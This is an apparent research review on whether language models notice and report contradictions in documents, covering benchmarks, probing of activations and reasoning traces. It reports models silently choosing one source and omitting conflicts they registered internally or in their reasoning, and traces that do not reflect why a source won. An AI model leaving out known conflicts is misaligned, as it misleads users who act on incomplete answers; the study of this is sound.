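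The logic may no longer be the main obstacle. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test much like the badge, login and ticket records. A model receives a list of spatial relations between objects that cannot all hold, and the prompt allows it to answer that they are inconsistent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, gave that answer in 99% of cases, compared with 58% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for GPT-4o. Without consistent lists for comparison, these figures don't measure false alarms, but they suggest that a good reasoning model can combine many statements when they are written out plainly. In ordinary text, a model first has to work out which statements to combine.

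A model may also score low partly because it leaves conflicts out of its answer even when it registers them internally. Yang and colleagues found internal signs of conflict in GPT-OSS-20B for every type they tested.

### A story with one fact reversed

Fiction is a demanding test of this kind of inference, because a reader has to keep track of who is where, who knows what, and what the rules of the story allow. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test called FlawedFictions from old short stories and fairy tales. They created each contradiction in several steps:

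1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the rest of the plot, and the researchers keep those of middling importance.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines and has to agree, in at least four of five attempts, that they create an error. At least three people then check the result.

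The human checkers accepted about 70% of the stories. This method is much safer than negating a random sentence, because the altered acts conflict with something the story has already established. But the filter probably removes some of the subtlest errors, because it keeps only those that GPT-4o recognises when shown where to look.

In one of the stories, a traveller named Michael Hart stops at a house where some girls give him a meal, then "went out and I did not see them again." Two men carry in a corpse and make him roast it on a spit. In the altered version, the girls notice his fear and stay close by, and when the men throw him out, they follow him with concerned faces. He can't have seen their faces if he never saw them again. A model also has to identify this as the error, and the roasted corpse as part of a ghost story.

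The test contains 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging about 730 words. A model must decide whether each story contains an error. If the story does, the model must also identify at least one sentence that introduces the error and one that establishes the fact it contradicts. In Hart's story, those could be the line about the girls staying close by and the line about never seeing them again. The last column below counts only altered stories.

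| Reader | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 73 | 83 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 68 | 87 | 72 |
| o1, low effort | 71 | 93 | 44 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 72 | 45 | 33 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 65 | 57 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 56 | 73 | 34 |
| English students | 76 | 84 | 64 | – |

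Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as accurate as the nine English students, who each read some of the 50 sampled stories. But it flagged 83% of the altered stories and located the error in only 64%, so it flagged about a fifth of them for the wrong reason, which a yes-or-no score would count as correct. Llama did this for more than a third.

The students mostly overlooked details, while the models misread characters who were bluffing, lost count of who was still alive, and treated magic as an error. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Raising o1's effort from low to high slightly lowered its accuracy. The same change made o3-mini more accurate overall, but it did worse on the score that requires locating the error.

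Ahuja and colleagues also created harder consistent stories by having GPT-4o add an explanation to each altered story to resolve its contradiction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on these, which suggests that they were reacting to the contradiction without taking the explanation into account. However, nobody checked whether the explanations resolved the contradictions, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

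In a second set of stories, averaging 2,700 words, no model got above 61% accuracy, and o1 located only 12% of the errors. These results are old, but no scores seem to have appeared for the leading models of 2026. In December 2025, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* still quoted the original 63% for o3-mini. GPT-5.5 scored 76% on FIND's much longer documents, which suggests that the leading models would score higher on these stories than the older ones did.

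### The exhibit that refutes the witness

In the *Ace Attorney* video games, the player is a defence lawyer who presents the piece of evidence that contradicts a witness's testimony. *TURNABOUTLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) turns 306 such moments from these games and the similar *Danganronpa* into a test. The model reads the witness's statements and descriptions of the characters and exhibits, then names one exhibit and one statement that conflict. A random guess would almost always be wrong, because the paper reports an average of 200 possible pairs, although its averages of 21 exhibits and 5.7 statements imply about 120.

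The researchers sorted the contradictions by the reasoning they require. These are shortened versions of their examples:

| Reasoning | Exhibit | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The victim died of a gunshot to the chest. | The shot came from behind. |
| Temporal | The shots came just after midnight on 25 December. | The shots came as she said it was almost Christmas. |
| Causal | The weapon has the defendant's fingerprints on it. | The defendant never touched the weapon. |
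| Behavioural | The victim's diary mentions a meeting with Hugh. | Hugh talked to nobody until the final bell. |
| Numerical | The victim died from a single blow. | The defendant hit her twice. |
| Physical | The victim wore a plain shirt. | He always wore a flowery shirt. |
| Spelling | The defendant's name is Maggey. | The name written in blood was hers, "Maggie". |

Finding the contradiction in the Christmas example takes several steps. The exhibit places the shots just after midnight on 25 December, when it was already Christmas Day. The witness says it was almost Christmas, which places them before midnight. Neither text mentions the other's time, so the model has to connect them using what it knows about the calendar.

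DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 12 models, at 45.7%. Models were generally strongest on numerical contradictions and weakest on temporal or causal ones. Accuracy fell with more reasoning steps, but not with more possible pairs. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from seeing why two statements conflict than from having many pairs to check. Models also tended to reason longer before wrong answers than before right ones, probably because they spend longer on harder cases.

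Giving models the full story so far, which averages about 44,000 words, raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by roughly 15% but lowered those of the two Llama 3.1 models. Given only the names of the characters and exhibits, four models still averaged about 15% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing from suggestive names and had memorised little of the games. As with FlawedFictions, there do not seem to be published scores for newer models.

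### Do stories and games flatter the models?

TurnaboutLLM guarantees a contradiction, so a model only has to find the most suspicious pair of evidence and testimony and never has to decide that a file is consistent. A game can fairly treat "it's almost Christmas", said at ten past midnight on Christmas Day, as a contradiction, but in a real investigation the speaker might loosely mean Christmas morning. A bullet fired from behind can also leave through the chest, and a dying person can misspell a name. By convention, players can assume that the games' writers have ruled out these explanations and that the exhibit is right and the witness wrong, but an investigator can't assume either.

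Half of the stories in FlawedFictions contain an error. If only 50 out of 1,000 did, then at the rates in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would correctly flag about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 290 others, so only one in eight of its reports would be correct. In the same set, o1 would correctly flag 22 and wrongly flag about 31. Claude looks better than o1 on a balanced test, but it would be much more tiring to use on files that are mostly consistent.

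In other ways, contradictions are harder to find in fiction than in company records. Company records don't have the magic found in some stories and have few unreliable narrators, and many of their contradictions involve numbers and dates that a model can compare directly. Absolute scores on stories and games are therefore a poor guide to performance on real files. The finding that multi-step contradictions are harder to detect is better supported, because it also holds for Wikipedia articles and personnel policies.

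Tests on naturally occurring contradictions remain scarce. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations, which found that 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. They also ran their own system on 750 pages of US Defense Department personnel policy without inserting any contradictions. Those pages contain 2,449 clauses, or about three million possible pairs. After several models voted on the system's findings, 30 candidates remained. The researchers confirmed two of them as real contradictions, but nobody knows how many others the system missed.

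## Do models mention a contradiction when nobody asks?

Models often don't mention a contradiction when nobody asks, and adding one sentence to the prompt can make them almost never mention it. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a name, such as that of a band's original lead singer, and gave it about 1,000 words of news in which two articles disagreed about the answer. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of its answers. When they added "Answer with only the full name" to the prompt, it gave both in 2 of 3,000 answers.

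### Why one document is enough

Someone who asks an ordinary question wants one answer, and a model can usually find it in one document. Suppose a manager gives a model the office file and asks when the employee arrived. The time is 9:00 in the guard's note and 10:00 in the door log. The model can give a complete answer with a source from the guard's note alone, and the manager hasn't asked it to check the door log too.

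*Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) distinguishes silent resolution from hallucination. No document supports a hallucinated answer, whereas one document supports "9:00" and another conflicts with it. This makes silent resolution hard to catch, because a manager who checks the answer against the guard's note will find 9:00 there. Automatic checks can miss it for the same reason. FActScore, a metric for factual accuracy, counts a claim as supported if any document supports it, so it would give "9:00" a perfect score.

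### Three answers in one text

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, adapted a common test in which a model must find one planted fact, the needle, in a long text. They planted three incompatible facts instead of one. For example, the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, was Fyrundell in one sentence, Zequarith in another and Dralveth in a third. Other questions were about the treaty that ended a conflict and the genus of a species. All the names are invented, and the text gives a model no good reason to prefer any of them.

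The texts were about 5,000 words of Wikipedia. Kurfalı and Östling varied how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the statements, their position in the text, the distance between them, and which name appeared in which statement. They also varied the subject of the question and whether the surrounding article was on a related topic. This produced 1,764 versions. The table shows how often some of the models gave each answer, in percent.

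| Model | One name | Several names | Declined or expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 14 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty". That is fair for Gemma 2 9B, but a user can also see that something is wrong from an answer that offers two or three capitals. If those answers count, the models signalled the conflict 17% of the time on average, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 35% of the time.

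The table also leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the strongest models that Kurfalı and Östling tried. In a pilot with the first 50 texts, both consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one answer. The researchers didn't test them further because the results were so consistent and the budget was limited.

This explains how Lovering and colleagues could cite the same study for opposite conclusions. Their statement that models "frequently detect the conflict" fits the pilot, while their suggestion that models detect such conflicts poorly fits the ten models in the main experiment and summarizes the paper better. But neither holds for models in general. In this test, the small models mostly did not mention the contradiction and the two large commercial ones mostly did, although 50 texts out of 1,764 are too few for a reliable rate.

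### What the prompt allows

The 2026 follow-up seems to show a decline, because GPT-5.2 mentioned far fewer conflicts than the older GPT-4.1. Östling and Kurfalı tested 12 models on collections of up to 34 news articles, with each collection in either one language or two. On the two-language collections, no model gave both names in more than 1% of its answers.

Most of that silence came with the instruction to give only the full name, which the researchers included to imitate a user who wants nothing else. They reran some of the tests without it:

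| Model and length of text | Both names, with the instruction | Both names, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

So the near-zero rates mostly measure how well models follow instructions. A model told to give only a name can hardly add that the articles disagree, though it could still give two names. The right-hand column better measures spontaneous flagging, and the rates there are still low. Nothing in the shorter prompt discouraged GPT-5.2 from mentioning the second name, yet the model left it out 63% of the time.

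Several things could explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4.1 had in the pilot. The news articles mention each name in passing, such as when "John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax" praises an album cover. Östling and Kurfalı also ran GPT-5.2 with the least reasoning it allows, and warn that their findings may not hold for leading models at full effort.

Some of the conflicts are also weak, because the articles could both be right. A band can have two original lead singers, a newspaper can have two editors, and a company can replace its CEO between one article and the next. A model that read the articles this way would have no contradiction to report, but an answer that gave only one of the names would still be incomplete.

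No comparable results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.5 found 76% of the inserted errors in Kensho's test, but the prompt told it to look for inconsistencies, so the result doesn't show whether it would mention them without being asked.

### Which version reaches the user

When a model gives only one version, its choice often depends on things that have little to do with which version is true. In the 2025 study, Kurfalı and Östling measured such effects through the probability each model assigned to the three names, and repetition had the most consistent effect. In their baseline layout, stating one name five times instead of once multiplied the odds of the model preferring it by 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and by 63 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the odds were even to begin with, that would raise the chance of choosing the repeated name from 50% to 70% for the 70B model and to 98%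 for the 8B model.

Repetition can be good evidence if the sources are independent. Five witnesses who separately saw the employee arrive at 9:00 are more convincing than one, but five websites that copied the same agency report are no more convincing than the report itself. The repeated sentences in this test were also copies.

Position also mattered, but differently for each model. When the statements were spread out near the end of the text, Gemma 2 27B preferred the last one in 96% of cases. The names also had an effect. In otherwise identical conditions, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing Zequarith as the capital were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth. Qwen 2.5 32B sometimes mentioned the conflict and explained its choice, but chose the most recent statement in one arrangement of the text and the most repeated one in another.

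In the 2026 study, the language of an article affected which of the two names models gave. Östling and Kurfalı ran each mixed-language collection twice, swapping the languages in which the names appeared. A model that gave the name from the English text both times was choosing by language. With 25,000 words of English and Russian news, GPT-5.2 did this in 80 of 120 comparisons, and it gave the name from the Russian text both times in 6. Random choice would produce about 30 of each. Models could generally find names in all-Russian collections, so poor Russian doesn't explain the result.

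The paper understates this effect when it concludes that factors other than language decide at least 90% of cases. It divides the count for each pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together, but each pair has only 120. An investigator who gives a model witness statements in English and Russian could therefore get an account that mostly follows the English ones and doesn't mention that the Russian ones differ.

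### Scoring a whole report

Counting names works for a question with a short answer, but a report can contain dozens of claims. *ConflictScore* is a way of measuring how far such a text ignores disagreement among its sources. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
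3. A program uses the labels to calculate two scores.

The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims that have at least one supporting document and at least one contradicting document. The second, CS-R, divides the number of documents that contradict each claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results over all claims. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model writes, "The employee arrived at 9:00, logged in at 9:05 and closed the ticket at 9:20." The file contains the guard's note, the door log, the server log and an email from a colleague who remembers the employee arriving at 9:00 but the ticket still being open at 9:30.

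| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Contested? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived at 9:00 | Guard's note, email | Door log | Yes | 1/3 |
| Logged in at 9:05 | Server log | None | No | 0 |
| Closed the ticket at 9:20 | Server log | Email | Yes | 1/2 |

Two of the three claims are contested, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R is the average of 1/3, 0 and 1/2, which is 0.28. FActScore would give the same sentence a perfect score because every claim has some support.

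The model can improve its score by mentioning the disagreement. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so both the server log and the email support "the ticket closed at 9:20 according to the server, but a colleague remembers it being open at 9:30", and that claim is no longer contested.

However, the method can't detect the contradiction among R1, R2 and R3, the three records about the order of events. An answer might repeat R1 (the login came after the badge entry) and R3 (the ticket closed after the login). R2, which puts the ticket's closing before the badge entry, doesn't contradict either claim by itself, so the answer gets a perfect score of zero even though the three records can't all be true.

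The researchers tested the labelling on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents. The evidence conflicts for 1,280 of the claims. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts with 98% precision. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that 28 were due to wrong or noisy labels in the data. The collection's definition of conflict is broad enough to include differing opinions about web design and population figures from different years.

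They then used the method to see what models do when nobody asks about conflicts. For each of 100 controversial topics, they gave each model web pages that disagreed and asked for a three-paragraph report. Contested claims made up 51% of the claims in the reports by GPT-5.4 mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 nano and 54% for Qwen3 32B.

Telling the models to hedge changed the share of contested claims by less than two percentage points, as did giving them a longer set of rules that included noting conflicts explicitly. The models may have largely ignored the instructions. Another possible explanation, raised in the paper, is that the score doesn't improve when models follow them. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the first step of scoring may split this into two claims, each of which another document contradicts. Scoring some reports written by careful humans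 would help show how much of the 51% comes from contradictions the models didn't mention.

The models also mostly sided with the majority of documents. GPT-5.4 mini's CS-R was 0.15, which implies that, on average, more than twice as many documents supported its contested claims as contradicted them. Siding with the majority is more defensible than picking a version at random, but it still hides the minority view from the reader.

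### When the task asks for every side

A model's failure to mention contradictions would be less worrying if it described them well when asked. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, tested this with ConfRAG, a dataset of 1,814 questions, each with about ten web pages averaging 2,000 words. One question is whether people should avoid dairy when they have a cold. Some pages advise avoiding it because a milk protein might increase mucus, while others call this a misconception.

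The pages for 57.2% of the questions contain explicit contradictions. The researchers selected questions that were likely to be controversial, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often web searches return conflicting pages.

A model has to group the pages by the answer they give, state each group's answer, and list its reasons. The researchers score each part from 0 to 1.

| | Grouping the pages | Stating the answers | Giving the reasons |
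|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The scores for answers and reasons are low even for people, probably because the program that marks them looks for particular keywords and can miss a paraphrase. The grouping score is more informative, and GPT-4.1 did much worse on it than people did. In 24% of its responses, it left out a page, listed one twice or made a similar mistake. The models tested are old, and the test doesn't measure spontaneous flagging because the prompt told them to separate the answers. But the results suggest that asking for every side would not have fully solved the problem with the models of early 2025.

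### Four estimates merged into one

When sources give conflicting numbers, a model can also blend them into a figure that appears in none of the sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Each model had to reply with one number.

In one case, an analyst's estimate was 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%. Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence as the distance the model moved away from the other sources, divided by the distance between them and the analyst:

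influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the analyst's figure. For Sonnet's estimate, the influence is between 0.82 and 0.91. A manager who received only "about 54%" would not know that the other sources put the figure near 82%.

The analyst's message also contradicted itself. It gave a 95% confidence interval 0.06 points wide (48.97–49.03%), but a study of 2,400 customers should have produced one about four points wide. When Pradhan and Goley asked Claude Opus 4.5 to review a claim like this on its own, it identified the flaw every time. In the group chats, a lone dissenter had almost the same influence over Opus with impossible statistics as with valid ones, averaging 0.67 and 0.68 across three subjects. For GPT-5.4, the figures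 were 0.48 and 0.58.

Some of these failures happen because the model doesn't recognize the problem. Opus spotted an impossible statistic in the marketing scenario only 15% of the time even when reviewing it alone, and GPT-5.4 spotted the one in the public health scenario only 20% of the time. The demand for one number also leaves no room for a warning, as does the instruction to give only a name.

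In a separate test, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requiring an estimate. When the one source that disagreed with the others described a plausible method but gave impossible statistics, the six models chose it 76–100% of the time, so the request for a single number isn't the whole explanation.

### When silence is the right choice

A model that reported every disagreement would be tiresome to use. Kurfalı cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. At that rate, a report based on 60 facts from Wikipedia would include about two contradicted ones, even if the model used no other source. Most of these contradictions would be minor, and readers given a list of them after every answer would soon stop reading it and miss the ones that mattered.

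Telling a model to look for errors can also make it discount valid evidence. Pradhan and Goley told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. This lowered the lone dissenter's influence on Sonnet 4.5 by 0.15 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid, so Sonnet became more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. Pradhan and Goley conclude that none of their prompts made the models discerning. This seems too strong for Opus 4.5, where the same instruction lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05.

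Whether a model should mention a disagreement depends mainly on what the user will do with the answer. Suppose a guard wrote that an employee arrived at 9:00, but the door log shows 9:01. A manager planning a meeting doesn't need to know about the difference. If a break-in happened at 9:00, however, that one-minute difference could clear the employee or make them a suspect. A warning is worth including when the expected harm from relying on the version the model chose outweighs the few seconds it takes to read the warning.

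It also matters whether the model has a good reason for its choice. A newspaper's correction replaces the original figure, and a later death toll usually replaces an earlier one, so a model can often use the newer number without comment. It has no such reason to choose Dralveth over Zequarith, or the English article over the Russian one. The user may also know something that would resolve the conflict, such as that the door's clock runs an hour fast, but can't use it without knowing the conflict exists.

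By these standards, the models' failure to mention the contradiction in the two needle studies is hard to defend, because the contradiction concerns what the user asked about and the text gives no grounds for preferring one answer. The 51% of contested claims in GPT-5.4 mini's reports is harder to judge, since ConflictScore counts trivial details and central findings equally.

A model can mention a conflict in one sentence. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a dataset of questions on which sources diverge, includes a question about how many people died in the 1918 flu pandemic. It lists both 20 million and 50 million as answers, and its preferred response is that the historical accounts conflict. Another question concerns the death of the cricketer Tony Greig, for which the dataset lists a heart attack and lung cancer as causes. A person with lung cancer can die of a heart attack, so a model that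 can establish how the two are connected should explain the connection instead of warning of a contradiction.

The hardest cases are requests for a bare answer. A person who wants only a name probably won't mind reading "Delcroft or Ashwren, the articles disagree". A program that copies the reply into a database may not be able to handle the extra words, so its developer would need to give the model a separate field for reporting conflicts.

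## Do models register contradictions that they do not report?

Models sometimes register contradictions that they do not report, at least when two short texts plainly disagree. Some models mention the disagreement in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer, and small models that give one-sided answers often show internal signs of the disagreement. The evidence is much weaker for contradictions that take several steps to see or are spread across a long file, and models probably fail to detect many of those.

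### Not noticing and not reporting

Suppose a model reads the office file and writes a timeline that doesn't mention the conflict between R1, R2 and R3. It may never have compared the three records, or it may have compared them and left out the result. The timeline looks the same either way, but the two explanations predict different things elsewhere:

| | The model didn't notice | The model noticed but didn't report |
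|---|---|---|
| Internal activity on contradictory and consistent versions | Much the same | Different |
| Written reasoning | No mention of the conflict | Often a mention |
| Effect of allowing a longer answer | Few new reports | More reports |
| Effect of reading the file in small pieces | More reports | Few new reports |

In earlier tests, models seem to have noticed some contradictions that they did not report. GPT-5.2, for example, gave both names far more often when the prompt no longer demanded only a name. An agent's output format can also keep it from reporting a conflict. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, models settled a conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and 98.8% of those runs contained no text in which to mention it. But GPT-5.5 missed 24% of the inserted errors in FIND even though the prompt asked for a list of them, so a demand for brevity can't explain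 those misses.

Asking a model whether it detected a contradiction is a poor test, because the question may prompt a comparison that the model hadn't made. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the contradiction inside the model.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They run the model on files that they have labelled contradictory or consistent, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each number. For a new file, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

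score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A high score means the file is probably contradictory. Probing doesn't change the model or require asking it about contradictions. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a random contradictory file scores higher than a random consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Yang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using 787 to 1,020 matched pairs for each of six types of conflict. For most types, the probes' AUC rose above 0.85 in the middle and late layers of Llama, and GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends.

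| Type | Example | Where the signal appears in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A researcher is at different universities in different years | Early layers |
| Ambiguity | Two men are called Peter Cusack, one a musician and one a rugby player | Early layers |
| Inferential | Premises point to different conclusions about whether a conductor loved music | Later layers |
| Misinformation | A true finding about a drug appears with invented rebuttals | Later layers |
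| Granularity | One diagnosis names a syndrome and another names the specific cause | Early and late layers, weaker between |
| Perspective | Texts disagree about extending the school day | Strongest in middle layers |

Yang and colleagues compared explicit and implicit conflicts within two types, and the signal was weaker for the implicit ones in both. Among inferential conflicts, the AUC stayed high at every layer for EntailmentBank, which contains science questions where two chains of reasoning end in openly incompatible conclusions. For FOLIO, which contains logic problems where a reader has to combine several premises to find the conflict, the AUC was lower in the early layers and fell again in the last ones. Among perspective conflicts, the AUC was high for texts that directly affirm or deny the same claim, but close to chance for news articles from AllSides that slant the same event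 differently. Those articles can all be true, so the AllSides result is weak evidence about contradictions. The FOLIO result is more relevant, and suggests that models partly fail to register conflicts that take several steps to find.

These probes may also have detected something other than conflict, such as the shorter length of most consistent versions. The temporal conflicts contain only 2.26 items on average, so removing one often leaves a single document, and a probe could succeed by distinguishing one document from two. That might explain why the temporal signal appears so early even though the researchers classify 93.5% of these conflicts as implicit. GPT-5 also wrote some of the invented rebuttals, so a probe could have detected its style. But the consistent AllSides versions also have articles removed, and the probe did badly on them, so removing text doesn't always make the consistent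 version easy to identify.

### Choosing a source and mentioning the conflict

Assefa and Cho (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Hidden Commitment*. They gave two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, pairs of documents that disagreed about one fact, such as whether Ireland gained independence in 1922 or 1985. In layer 13 of Qwen's 24, they found a pattern of activations that showed which document the model was drawing its answer from, with an AUC of 0.99. The pattern affects the answer, since strengthening it raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 52% to 75%, and reversing it lowered the share to 32%.

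Some of the neurons that feed this pattern responded more strongly when the two documents disagreed than when the second copied or paraphrased the first. Both versions contain two documents, so the number of documents can't explain the difference. But the stronger response doesn't show that the model registered a contradiction, because two documents can make different answers more likely without anything in the model representing the fact that they conflict.

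A separate pattern, in layer 17 just before the answer begins, predicted less reliably whether Qwen would mention the disagreement (AUC 0.77). Even when the prompt told Qwen to describe any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers.

Assefa and Cho then took 109 questions on which Qwen had ignored this instruction and strengthened the layer-17 pattern while Qwen answered them again. Qwen now mentioned the conflict in up to 29 cases, or 46 with a further adjustment against taking sides. For example, it had originally answered that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989. With the pattern strengthened, it wrote that one document gave 1996 and the other 1989. The information it needed was therefore available, but strengthening the pattern may have caused Qwen to compare the dates instead of revealing a comparison it had already made.

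### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can detect information that plays no part in a model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives several reasons why a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may rely on something correlated with the property of interest, later layers may ignore the information, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

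Removing a signal from a model's activations and seeing whether its answers change can test whether the model uses that signal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, breaking the activations down into thousands of features and removing small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Yang and colleagues also altered activations, but to reduce the model's preference for the documents that came first, which doesn't test whether it uses the conflict signal.

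A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, altering some activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count in them. The weak signal for FOLIO therefore does not prove that Llama failed to register those conflicts.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They had altered half of the conclusions, mostly by reversing their meaning, so many contradicted what the premises implied. The model answered "yes" every time, but an internal probe distinguished valid conclusions from altered ones with an AUC of 0.96.

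The model's own token probabilities did nearly as well, at 0.89. The model gave "no" a relatively higher probability for the altered conclusions, but never enough to outweigh "yes". Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The apparent hidden knowledge was mostly a strong bias towards "yes", which researchers can detect without a probe if they can see the token probabilities. When Villuri and colleagues gave the model long paths through a grid to follow, neither method did much better than chance (0.58 and 0.54), which is what we would expect if the model hadn't worked out the answer.

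### What happens when someone asks directly

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say about a conflict when asked about it with what they say during an ordinary task. The conflicts were between instructions, not pieces of evidence. A prompt told a model to act as two opposing characters at once, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest, and gave neither priority. The model was then asked either an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, or whether the two characters were compatible.

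| Share of responses | Asked about compatibility | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Called the two incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Only mentioned a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned neither | 4% | 50% |

The gap appeared in all five models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and was largest for Llama. Of the answers that seemed to compromise, 35% leaned towards one character.

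Lee and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply fail to recognise the conflict. That is reasonable for these prompts, but the 96% rate of mentioning some conflict when asked may overstate how well the models recognise one. All eight pairs of characters were opposites, so a model that finds tension between any two characters would also score well. GPT-4's false alarms in *WikiContradict* show that models can find false conflicts in documents too.

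The result applies only partly to documents. It shows that a model can describe a conflict when asked and still leave it out of its work, which probably also happens when two short documents give different dates. But the character descriptions were next to each other in a short prompt, so the model did not have to search for the conflict. In a 60-page filing, a model has to find the two passages before it can notice that they contradict each other.

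The reasons for not reporting a conflict also differ. The prompts told the models to respond in the first person as the combined character, and discussing the instructions would break that role. A person asked to play both buyer and seller might also do so without comment. When evidence is contradictory, by contrast, at least one statement must be false, and the user may act on a false one. The 50% in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often models conceal conflicts between documents that they have noticed.

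### Does the written reasoning show why one source won?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show what they detected without the use of a probe. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and answers of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each question came with a document that contradicted knowledge the models had already demonstrated. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their answers, which is direct evidence that models detect conflicts they don't report. Claude mentioned it more often in its answers, so silence about a conflict in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model missed it.

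The most common failure was to follow the document without mentioning any conflict. Luo and colleagues say the model never registered the conflict in these cases, but they infer this from what the model wrote, and the probe studies show why that inference is unreliable. Their results do suggest that models are less likely to flag subtle conflicts. In a separate test with realistic tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

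A trace that mentions a conflict may not explain why the model preferred one side. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions, again with documents that contradicted the right answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

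The reasoning for these opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning for matching answers, scoring 0.784 and 0.817 on a similarity measure where unrelated questions scored 0.140. For example, a document said that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. In both responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was an astronomer who discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then accepted in one response that there might be another Seki who was a politician, and objected in the other that the document's claim didn't match what it knew.

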